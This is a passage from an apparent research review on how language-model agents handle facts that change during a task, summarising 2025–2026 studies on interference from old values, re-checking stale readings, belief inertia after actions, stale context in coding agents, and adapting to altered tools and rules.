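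Which old value a model gives in place of the current one is less clear. With eight old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most recent one in 44% of its old-value errors, compared with the 12.5% expected if it chose evenly among them. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, all naming one of the last two old values. In Wang and Sun's tests, models' answers shifted towards the earliest values instead, but those models had to track many categories at once. Missing an update could also make a model give a recent old value, so the renaming test is better evidence of interference.

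*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared different kinds of filler using five small open models. Each text contained a sentence that gave, for example, a river's secret code, and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When the same space was filled with sentences in the same format, some of which gave the river another code, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

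Sentences about the same river caused nearly all the damage. In texts of 2,048 tokens, one such sentence reduced the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the original code to about a quarter of its value without filler. Six or more reduced it to about 3%. When texts of up to 2,048 tokens contained no rival code, the five models were right at least 97% of the time.

These rival codes aren't old values. Liu placed the original sentence at a random point in the text, so a rival could come after it, and the model wasn't told which code was current. A model that answered with a rival code hadn't necessarily failed to update. The experiment shows that conflicting statements compete and that neutral text mostly doesn't, but it can't show how well models use order to choose between conflicting statements.

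Two other experiments kept length the same and varied how closely the surrounding text resembled the target. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), three models answered perfectly among 300 records when the other records were unrelated to the target. Their accuracy fell to between about 85% and 97% when the other records had the same format as the target but described different things. In *MUDDLE* (2026), GPT-5 mini did slightly worse with extra documents on the same topic than with random documents of equal length.

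### Does length do any harm by itself?

The main evidence that the length of the text causes errors comes from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Performance fell even in tests where the added text was only blank space, and in others where the models couldn't attend to the added text.

Liu argues that the second method creates its own problem. Hiding text from a model while keeping the original position numbers leaves long gaps in the numbering, which did not occur in the model's training. On the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it.

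But Liu also found that about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space reduced the same model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 59% to 36%. Ordinary neutral text of that length reduced it only to 57.5%. The two sides were partly measuring different abilities, because copying a stated fact is easier than reasoning about an exam question. An agent has to do both, so length may still make its planning worse even if length has little effect on whether the agent finds the right room.

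### Results on newer models

In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared two kinds of interference in 39 models. As part of this comparison, they repeated the test with 46 categories, each updated 3 to 300 times. Average accuracy at reporting the last value fell from 85% to 2%. Their version of the endurance score has a maximum of about 188, so dividing a model's score by that maximum gives its average accuracy over the range of update counts on a logarithmic scale.

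| Model | Score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170.3 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 137.8 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 123.6 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 118.6 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 53% |
| o1 | 22.0 | 12% |

Newer models didn't always do better. For example, GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1. Chattaraj and Raj also found no significant relation between model size and score. That may be because they included closed models, whose sizes they had to estimate, whereas Wang and Sun used only open models for this analysis.

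Some of these scores probably measure something other than interference. A model would score 22.0 if it answered everything correctly at 3 updates and nothing correctly at 10 or more. Such a complete failure would be strange for a model as capable as o1, and empty or cut-off replies could produce the same score. Across all the models, 42.5% of the errors were failures to give any value, while 56% were old values from the right category. Some of the models also have context windows of 8,000 tokens, which can't hold the 13,800 updates in the longest inputs.

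The process may be less gradual than the smooth curve suggests. When Chattaraj and Raj repeated a test with 200 or more updates, results often alternated between more than 85% correct and less than 5%. Averaging such runs gives a middling score that matches neither result.

*PI-LLM Bench* lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that fail as earlier models did, but gives no scores for them. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly with 256 old values in the text, while GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times even after brief reasoning. These results are compatible because Guo and colleagues asked about a single variable, while the other tests asked about 46 categories at once. By 2025 the best models could follow one value through hundreds of changes, but most still lost accuracy when they had to follow dozens of values at once, though Claude Opus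 4.5 lost much less than the others. Neither replication ran the 46-category test on the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know whether the curve still holds for them.

Guo and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on a harder task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 read logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then had to say what a given slot contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached its output limit on 9 others. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the text stated the final contents.

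Interference could cause these failures, but so could the accumulated error that the long-task explanation describes. Each operation moves whatever the slots contain at the time, so one mistake carries over into later steps. A model that handled 99.9% of operations correctly would get through all 2,048 without a mistake only 13% of the time, although not every operation affects every question.

### What this means for an agent that books a room

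Wang and Sun's task is artificial, and a short program could solve it by overwriting each value as it reads the list. An agent that can run code could do the same with its own log. It could also reopen the calendar, which contains only the current room. The tests show what happens when a model has to rely on reading alone, as agents often do because nothing prompts them to use a tool.

They also involve far more changes than most agents will encounter. A meeting might move once or twice. Medium-sized and large models made no errors at 3 updates, even with 46 categories to report. The number of old values therefore can't explain why a capable model that has read "Room 7" would send an invitation for Room 4. It is a more plausible cause of errors in long monitoring jobs, where an agent reads the status of many machines every few minutes.

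Repetition of the old value may matter more for ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues tested dialogues in which the user mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old preference at least 75% of the time, though the repeated mention could have looked like another change of mind. When the message explicitly described the preference as a past one, the model still gave it about a quarter of the time. In a follow-up with identical messages, moving such a reminder closer to the question raised the share of old answers from 15% to 37% without lengthening the text. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either version of the follow-up.

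An agent's own draft agenda can act as such a reminder. If the agent opens it again at step 20, "Room 4" becomes one of the most recent things in its context. This may mislead weaker models even when the meeting has moved only once.

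## Do agents look again when something may have changed?

Those tests gave the models every update. To test whether agents go back to a source, an experimenter has to change a value after the agent has read it and leave the agent free to read it again. Kadu and colleagues ran such experiments with their EnvOS framework in September 2026.

### A clinic session that moves

In the clinic task, the agent books a patient into a vaccination session. It finds the patient's email address in a mailbox, checks a calendar for clashes, and reads the session's location on the booking portal's sessions page. When the agent later opens the booking form, the portal moves the session to another clinic without announcing the change. The sessions page then shows the new location, and the agent can reopen that page at any time within its limit of 48 actions.

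At each step, the harness gives the model the current page and a list of the model's own earlier actions and short notes, but no earlier pages. Once the agent has left the sessions page, its only record of the old location is what it wrote down itself.

Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions.

| What the agent saw before confirming | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
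| No extra information | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

The gap between the last two conditions is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003, corrected for all 12 tests in the study). The two successes with the reminder alone could easily be due to chance.

All 16 failures in the first condition and all 14 in the second were bookings at the old location. The single failure in the third condition ended without a booking. The clinics came from a pool of four, so a careless agent should have booked some patients at clinics unrelated to the session. This pattern doesn't fit the long-task explanation well.

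If the updating-cost explanation is right, a reminder should help only as far as it gets the agent to reopen the source. Here the agent followed the link in just one of the 16 runs. Showing the location worked far better, but Kadu and colleagues point out that this gave the agent the new value, made the conflict with the old one visible, and saved the agent the actions needed to navigate back. The experiment can't separate these effects.

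The 0 of 16 result doesn't show that Opus 5 ignored an update, because nobody had told it about one and the task didn't ask it to read the location again before booking.

### An insurance limit that changes

The same researchers' second task produced a very different result for the same model. The agent works for an insurer and has to approve a claim for the correct amount:

$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit})$$

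The agent reads the limit on the customer's policy record, and the limit changes later, when the agent opens the approval form. In one case, the claim less the deductible came to 2,694.51 and the limit rose from 1,550 to 3,050. An agent that uses the old limit approves 1,550, and one that just copies the new limit approves 3,050. To get the correct amount, 2,694.51, the agent has to redo the calculation with the new limit.

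Three models each handled ten claims twice, once with no extra information and once with the current policy record shown again before approval.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra information** | | | |
| Completed correctly | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reopened the policy page after the change | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Approved an amount based on the old limit | 0 | 9 | 9 |
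| **Policy shown again** | | | |
| Completed correctly | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Approved an amount based on the old limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without extra information, the number of runs in which the models succeeded equaled the number in which they reopened the policy page. When the form showed the policy again, no model used the old limit. Sonnet 5 still failed once because it formatted its final report incorrectly after a correct approval, and Gemini failed five times because it used all 40 allowed actions before approving anything.

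In another 12 runs, four per model, the claim's own limit stayed the same. The models approved the right amount every time, so they could do the task when nothing relevant changed.

Opus 5 may have looked again here, but not in the clinic task, because of how the instructions were worded. The insurance instructions define the limit as the one on the policy record "as it stands when you approve", and they warn that an approval is final. The clinic instructions only say that the sessions page lists where each session runs. But Sonnet 5 and Gemini had the same insurance instructions as Opus 5 and almost never looked again, so the wording can't be enough. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody has run the clinic task with a phrase like the insurance one.

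When the form showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 reopened the policy page in eight of ten runs. It apparently needed to see a conflicting number before it checked the page again. The instruction to use the limit in force at approval prompted it to do so only once.

The samples are small, with one attempt per claim in each condition. Sonnet 5's improvement is significant when tested alone (p = 0.008) but not after correction for the 12 tests (p = 0.08), and Gemini's is not significant even when tested alone (p = 0.06). Gemini also received its screenshots through different software, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the models.

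In the Claude models' insurance runs, the limit also changed quickly, typically about 20 seconds after the agent had last read it, and the agent approved the claim a little over a minute later. By the re-checking calculation given earlier, an agent with no hint that the limit might change would usually be right to trust such a recent reading. Opus 5 had a hint in the insurance task but none in the clinic task, at least until the reminder appeared.

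### How old is the reading?

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (October 2025, revised 2026), Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested whether models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. Their test set, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool to look something up or change something, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer. For example, a user who has booked a flight might later ask whether the booking went through.

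Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how long the user waited before the last question. The average waits depend on how fast things change in the scenario.

| Scenarios | Example | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 slow | Published regulations | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| 25 moderate | Reservations | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| 22 fast | Stock markets | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

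For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer from what it already had. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges leaned strongly one way. That should make the test easier, because it leaves out the cases that people find difficult.

They scored the models with a normalized alignment rate:

$$\text{alignment} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{call}} + p_{\text{skip}}\right)$$

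Here $p_{\text{call}}$ is how often the model used the tool when people thought it should, and $p_{\text{skip}}$ is how often it didn't use it when people thought it should answer directly. A model that always uses the tool scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. A model that never uses the tool, or that guesses, also averages 50%.

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation contain exactly the same text, so models had no way to tell them apart, and the best of 18 scored just over 55%. Even when every message carried its date and time, no model scored above 65%. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Trouble subtracting one time from another doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since stating the elapsed time outright raised them by at most four percentage points and didn't help most models at all.

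Some models used the tool too often and others too rarely. Without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B used it almost every time, while the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly reused the old result. Adding timestamps made most models use the tool more often, including when people thought it unnecessary, but did not make them much better at recognizing which results were out of date.

Reasoning before answering made little or no difference to the Qwen3 models, apparently because their reasoning rarely referred to the time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp, even though every message in the conversation had one.

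Models did use the tool more often in conversations with more turns, even when the waits were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may use the number of turns to judge how old a result is, although turn count is a poor guide to elapsed time.

Adding a sentence to the instructions that asked models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small models to judge when to look again helped them much more.

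The right answers in this test are people's preferences, which may not match the best policy. The researchers also rejected submissions from judges who repeatedly wanted a new look-up after a short wait but not after a long one, which built in the assumption that older readings need more checking. That assumption is reasonable, and the models did poorly even with it. But these models are more than a year old, and a leading model of late 2026 may respond more to timestamps.

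### Changes that the request doesn't mention

Agents can also fail to check what they learned in training. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) studied this with agents that could search the web. Old beliefs from training aren't stale beliefs in the strict sense, but the agent faces a similar choice between relying on them and looking again.

The researchers used 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. They wrote two kinds of question for each event. The direct kind asks about the fact itself, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect question about Hoare asks, without naming him, which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for an anthology on programming languages.

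An agent might leave Hoare off its list by chance, without having found out that he had died. To guard against this, Phukan and colleagues first asked the model each indirect question three times without web access, and kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. If the agent then left that person out once it could search, it had probably found out about the death.

They tested eight models, each with little or no reasoning ("low effort") and with much more ("high effort"). The table shows accuracy when all the models used the same search tool.

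| Model | Deaths, direct, high effort | Deaths, indirect, low effort | Deaths, indirect, high effort | Offices, indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 31.0% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
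| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | No result | 78.0% | 92.2% |

When agents used their developers' own search tools, which most users have, the median gap between direct and indirect questions about deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For questions about offices, the gap was 18.7 and 15.0 points, respectively. So the agents often failed to find news that a question depended on, even though they could nearly always find it when asked directly.

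Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures by what the agent had searched for. For deaths, in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures came from agents that had run no search or had searched only for other parts of the request. Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the questions about deaths at low effort and on 23% at high effort. When it ran two or more searches, it was right almost 80% of the time, about as often as the other models.

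More reasoning helped almost entirely by making agents search. In cases involving deaths, moving from low to high reasoning effort reduced failures in which the agent made no relevant search by an average of 28.9 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points.

The models already had the date, their training cutoff, and instructions to search before answering if a fact might have changed. As with the reminder in the clinic task, many facts still went unchecked despite this general advice.

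Agents that did search failed in several ways. At high effort, DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked for a veteran of the New German Cinema to put together a television programme. It searched for whether the filmmaker Edgar Reitz was still alive, but for Alexander Kluge it searched only for whether his television work was "still active". It found that his production company was in business and recommended him, at least three months after his death. In another case, it searched for whether the car engineer Ed Iskenderian was alive, but every result was from before his death. GLM-5.1 recommended the quarterback Craig Morton even though its search results included an obituary of him.

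The smaller gap for offices suggests that models partly account for how often things change. Models were more inclined to check whether a person still held a post than whether that person was alive, and Phukan and colleagues think this is because officeholders change regularly. They argue that a good strategy should also weigh how much the answer depends on the fact. For example, a death is rare, but it makes any invitation to that person useless.

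These failures could also occur because the agent doesn't notice that it has made an assumption it could check. A recommendation to invite someone assumes that the person is alive, but the answer never states this. The situation-model explanation predicts that agents will miss this sort of connection. The clinic task doesn't have this ambiguity, because the agent enters the location in a field on the form.

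### Events that arrive during a task

In Gaia2, a benchmark by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), some changes reach the agent without it having to search for them. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps. Its clock keeps running while the model generates a response, so a friend may reply or a meeting may move before the agent has chosen its next action.

Two groups of scenarios are relevant to whether agents look again when something may have changed. In one, the agent has to adapt to new events. For example, it puts a property viewing in the calendar and has to change the entry if the friend who is coming suggests another time. In the other, the agent has to act at the right moment, for example by ordering a cab if colleagues haven't answered within three minutes.

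GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, completing 42% of scenarios, but it failed on the time-sensitive ones. Kimi-K2 was the best open model, with 21%. These models are from 2025. The totals also cover searching, handling ambiguous requests and working with other agents, so they don't measure how well an agent notices change.

Gaia2's design makes it weak evidence about whether agents check for changes. Before each step, the harness adds waiting notifications to the agent's context, and with the default settings these include all high-priority events. An agent that then fails to change the calendar entry has probably received the notification and not acted on it. Froger and colleagues also score only actions that change something, so an agent can read its messages repeatedly with no penalty except the time it takes. A model that checked constantly would be penalized far less here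 than in the judgments of Cheng and colleagues.

### Failure to look or failure to update?

The EnvOS experiments come closest to separating the two. Across the clinic task and the three insurance comparisons, the page showed the agent the current value before it acted in 46 runs. The agent never acted on the old value in those runs, but it did in 34 of the 46 matching runs without that information. These totals mix tasks and models, so they aren't a general failure rate, and a true rate of around 6% could still produce no failures in 46 runs. But they are strong evidence that these agents can replace a single old value with a new one that is in plain view.

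There are exceptions. In an earlier, exploratory round of the clinic task, Kadu and colleagues showed the current location without a reminder. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten runs, but Sonnet 5 in only six. In at least two of its four failures, Sonnet 5 booked the old location although the page had shown it the new one.

Agents' failure to look also explains most of the errors about deaths in the work of Phukan and colleagues, but fewer of those about offices. For the median combination of model and effort, half of the failures about offices occurred when agents hadn't searched directly for whether the person still held the post. In the other half, agents had searched for this and not found the answer, or had the answer in their context and didn't use it, and only not using an answer they had is a failure to update.

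So for silent changes, the updating-cost explanation is right about where the error usually comes from, but it is less clear why agents don't look. If they weighed the effort of a check against its benefit, the age of a reading should matter a great deal, but it mattered little in the models Cheng and colleagues tested. If they were waiting for a prompt, the reminder in the clinic task should have worked, but it nearly always failed. However, following the link meant leaving a form that was ready to submit, so the agent may have skipped the check because of the extra steps. None of these experiments varied only the effort of a check, which would be needed to tell the two versions of the explanation apart.

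## Do agents take in what the environment shows them after they act?

In the clinic and insurance tasks, the agent had to look again to discover a change. Changes that the agent makes itself should be easier to track, because every action brings a reply. If the agent tries to move the design review to Room 7, the calendar either confirms the move or reports that the room is taken. The harness adds that reply to the context automatically, so if the agent is then wrong about the room, it isn't because it failed to check.

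### A belief that turns wrong when the agent acts

In an April 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined agents that ignored what they had just seen in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. For example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop, reasons that it still needs to find one, and goes off to search. To find out when such agents go wrong, the researchers measured the agents' beliefs at three moments around a single action.

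For each case, they turned the fact that the agent had overlooked into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They added the question to the agent's history and, as described earlier, corrected for the lean that the model shows without any history:

$$\beta(h, q) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h, q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset, q)\big]$$

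Here $\ell$ is the score the model gives an answer as its next word, $h$ is the history, $q$ is the question and $\emptyset$ is an empty history. Multiplying $\beta$ by $+1$ if the true answer is yes, or by $-1$ if it is no, makes the result positive when the agent's belief is right and negative when it is wrong.

Suppose the key is in the box. With the history, the model gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of 5, a lean of $-2$. Without the history, the scores are 1 and 2, a lean of $-1$. Subtracting the second lean from the first gives a belief value of $-1$, so the agent wrongly believes that the key is not in the box.

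The researchers checked the method by comparing its answers with the agent's next written thought in 100 sampled cases. The answers matched the thought 96% of the time when it implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

They then took 100 cases in which an agent had neglected an observation. Some of the agents had learned by imitating expert runs and others from rewards. The trained agents in the paper used small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B.

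| When the researchers asked | What the history contained | The agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Everything up to the previous observation | Close to neutral |
| After the action, before its result | The same, plus the action | Strongly wrong |
| After the result | The same, plus the new observation | Slightly less wrong, but still wrong |

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The agent apparently formed a belief from what it expected the action to do, and the observation barely changed it. In people, by contrast, a failed prediction can prompt an update. A calendar agent would show the same problem if it tried to move the review to Room 7, read that the room was taken, and carried on as if the move had worked. That belief isn't strictly stale, but an agent that ignores replies could keep a stale one just as easily.

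The researchers chose these cases because the agent had ignored the observation, so the cases can't show how often this happens. The choice also made the last reading almost certain to be wrong, because the method's readings nearly always match the agent's next thought, and in these cases the agent ignored the observation in that thought. The earlier readings are more informative because they place the start of the error at the action.

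The researchers then added a description of the environment's true state to the end of the history in the same 100 cases. The belief values became positive and the agents completed markedly more tasks, so they could use the right information when given it in this form. However, the description gave the agents the conclusion they should have drawn from the observation, so the test doesn't distinguish an agent that misread the observation from one that understood it and kept its old belief.

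Long histories don't seem to be the cause, because 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia when the researchers kept only the last two turns. This also rules out a build-up of old values over many steps as the cause, though the agent's own recent expectation could still have competed with what it saw.

### How many failures involve the environment?

Wang and colleagues report that neglected observations were the main kind of failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a separate team (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,132 runs on a wider range of tasks, including web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Of these runs, 1,995 failed, and an AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories.

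The "environment" category includes changes that the agent fails to detect. For instance, an agent may overlook a permission error and issue more commands that depend on the failed one. A database agent may also keep using a column's old name in queries after someone renames it, in which case it holds a stale belief in the strict sense.

This category accounted for 17.3% of the failures on operating-system tasks and 11.3% on web tasks. It was more common for Claude Sonnet 4, at 32.5% of its failures overall and 44.3% on operating-system tasks. Most of GPT-5 mini's failures were planning errors. (One caption in the paper gives older versions of both models for what appear to be the same runs.)

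These shares only roughly measure undetected change, because the category also includes disturbances such as slow pages and a robot's slipping gripper. The judge probably put some undetected changes in other categories, too. The paper's example of "history error accumulation", for instance, is an agent that treats a silently failed command as successful, which is nearly the same mistake as overlooking a permission error. The judge agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 failed runs, but a sample that small is weak evidence of how reliably it separates such similar categories.

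### Edits that make earlier readings false

A coding agent makes some of the information in its context outdated as it works. For example, when it rewrites a function it has read, the old version stays in its context. In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this outdated material builds up, using TraceBench, a data set they released in September 2026.

They treat the context as a collection of records. Each record has a text, the part of the code that the text is about, and the step at which it entered the context. A record is stale if what it conveys about the code was true at that step but is false now. If $C_t$ is the set of records in the context at step $t$, $w_t$ is the state of the code, and $\phi_r(w)$ means that record $r$ is true of state $w$, the stale set is

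$$S_t = \{\, r \in C_t : \phi_r(w_t) \text{ is false} \,\}$$

Reading a file or running a search doesn't change the code, so only an edit can make a record stale. If the agent reads the new version of a function, it gains a true record but keeps the false one. Unless the harness removes or replaces records, the stale set therefore never shrinks:

$$S_t \subseteq S_{t+1}$$

There is an exception that Yu and colleagues don't consider. If the agent undoes an edit, the old record becomes true again.

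The model also receives its whole context again with every request. If each of $W$ edits makes another $\delta$ tokens stale, the tokens from edit $k$ appear in at least $W - k + 1$ later requests. Over the whole run, the model receives at least

$$\delta\,\frac{W(W+1)}{2}$$

stale tokens. With 30 edits that each make 500 tokens stale, this comes to 232,500 tokens.

Some stale records still match the file word for word. Suppose a function calls `load`, and the agent changes the line at the top of the file that determines which `load` the program uses. The function's text stays the same, but it now does something different. Comparing the agent's copy of the function with the file would not reveal the problem. To notice it, the agent has to know how the function depends on that line. According to the situation-model explanation, agents lack this kind of knowledge.

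Yu and colleagues measured how much stale material a real agent holds by running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks. In each task, the agent had to update a software project from one version to the next. At 403 points where the agent was about to make an edit, they compared the material it held with the code it needed.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Held tokens that the agent didn't need | 73.4% |
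| Unneeded tokens that were stale | 72.3% |
| Needed tokens that the agent didn't hold | 58.5% |

About 53% of everything the agent held was stale (the product of the first two figures). The unneeded material grew from an average of 4,400 tokens before the first edit to 23,000 after the thirtieth.

An AI judge, GPT-5.4, produced these labels with the help of fixed rules, and nobody has yet checked them by hand. The judge used the developers' own solution to decide what the agent needed, so code that would have helped with a different valid solution counted as unneeded. The results come from one agent on one set of tasks.

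TraceBench measures the stale records in an agent's context, but not whether the agent acts on them. An agent that has rewritten a function also has its own edit in the context, and may never rely on the older copy. Opus 4.8 solved 58.3% of tasks from this benchmark without any special cleaning of its context, so a large amount of stale text evidently doesn't prevent success.

The missing code may be a greater problem. Suppose the agent changes a function so that it reports an error when a setting is missing. The function that starts the server calls it and now has to handle that error, but the agent has never read the server function. Of the 3,545 pieces of code that the judge marked as needed, 2,721 lay outside the place the agent was about to edit. An agent that replaced every old value would still have to find these connections.

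### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

A reply that reveals a problem helps only if the agent works out what it means. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on command-line tasks in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. Their method, AGNI, identifies an assumption behind a successful run, such as permission to write to a certain folder. It then changes the environment so that the assumption is false, but leaves the task the same. AGNI keeps the changed environment only if the original solution no longer works there and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once.

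Seven models attempted each task five times. On 140 tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, their average success rate fell from 84.1% in the original environment to 53.4% in the altered one. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 78.6% to 29.4%. The average drop was 26.0 percentage points on a second set of tasks and 16.5 on a third. On every set, the agents encountered the altered part of the environment in at least 90.7% of attempts.

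An AI judge then read the runs in the altered Endless Terminals tasks and recorded how far each agent got.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognized the change about equally often, but Grok-4.20 failed to diagnose it in nearly a third of the runs where it had noticed a change. Weaker models also tended to repeat the approach that had just failed. When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed but not how to respond, the agents regained an average of 71.7% of the success they had lost. Much of the difficulty was therefore in identifying the change during the task.

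The comparison favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues used it to create the altered tasks, confirm that they were solvable, and judge the runs. The agents' mistaken assumptions also weren't strictly outdated beliefs. The folder was already read-only when the agent started, and the agent assumed it could write there because of its training, not because of anything it had read. But the results show that an agent can receive evidence against an assumption, realize that something is wrong, and still not correct the assumption.

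The choice of training tasks seems to matter. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary tasks, which raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered tasks, the trained model solved 27.6% of the altered test tasks and still solved 56.2% of the originals. This fits the earlier idea about gating that a model won't learn to respond to unexpected changes if its training includes none.

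### Tools that stop working

An agent can also hold an outdated belief about which of its tools work. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents had three groups of calendar tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The others returned a failure message.

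Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After that, B kept working in some runs, A started working again in others, and in the rest the agent had to use C, which had never worked before. The agents received no notice of any change. The table shows the share of turns on which they completed the task in this third period, with 16 runs per cell.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
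|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst on turns that needed C. Any agent that had tried C earlier had seen it fail, so it had to reconsider a belief that had been correct until then. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed to call a working calendar group on 57% of these turns.

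GPT-5.5 may not have learned which group worked, despite its high completion rate. Only about a quarter of its calls in the C condition went to C, because it often called several groups on the same turn. Ye counted a turn as complete even if the agent also called failing tools, so GPT-5.5 had little reason to choose between groups.

A stricter measure multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

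$$\Phi = \prod_{k} s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of calls sent to the right group after change $k$. An agent with a share of 90% after each of two changes scores 0.81, and one with a share of 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. When Ye told it to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure, its score rose to 0.86. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only went from 0.25 to 0.32. The stronger models could evidently understand the failure messages but needed a rule for what to do next.

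### Rules that change

Sometimes an agent can't tell from any single reply what has changed and has to infer it from a pattern of worse results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. For each case, the agent chose one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined how good the choice was. The agent could test the rule on cases of its own before deciding. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. Another factor replaced one of the relevant factors, and one that remained began to have the opposite effect.

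The researchers scored the agents so that random choices would average 0 and perfect choices 100. Six of the eight models tested did clearly better than chance before the change. These six lost an average of 26.9 points on the first batch of cases after it. Part of that loss is understandable, since an agent has little reason to suspect a change before its results get worse. But the six had still not fully recovered by the last two batches, when they scored 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

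Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall score, 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. The eight models scored 6.2 points higher on average when the rule stayed the same than when it changed.

The researchers also asked agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes eligible for this comparison, and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one had reversed. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the new factor but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed the new factor. Interference would produce this result, because the reversed factor keeps its name while its old meaning competes with the new one. But a reversal is also harder to detect, since the agent has to get the factor's direction right both before and after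 the change.

Agents that repeated their old tests after the change were more likely to recognize it. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten per episode, while GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one. When agents had to run more tests, the average number of distinct tests rose from 33.9 to 53.8 per episode, but scores fell by 2.0 points. Under the updating-cost explanation, scores should have improved if the agents had simply been reluctant to run tests. They may have chosen uninformative tests or drawn the wrong conclusions from the results.

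## Do agents act on an update they have already received?

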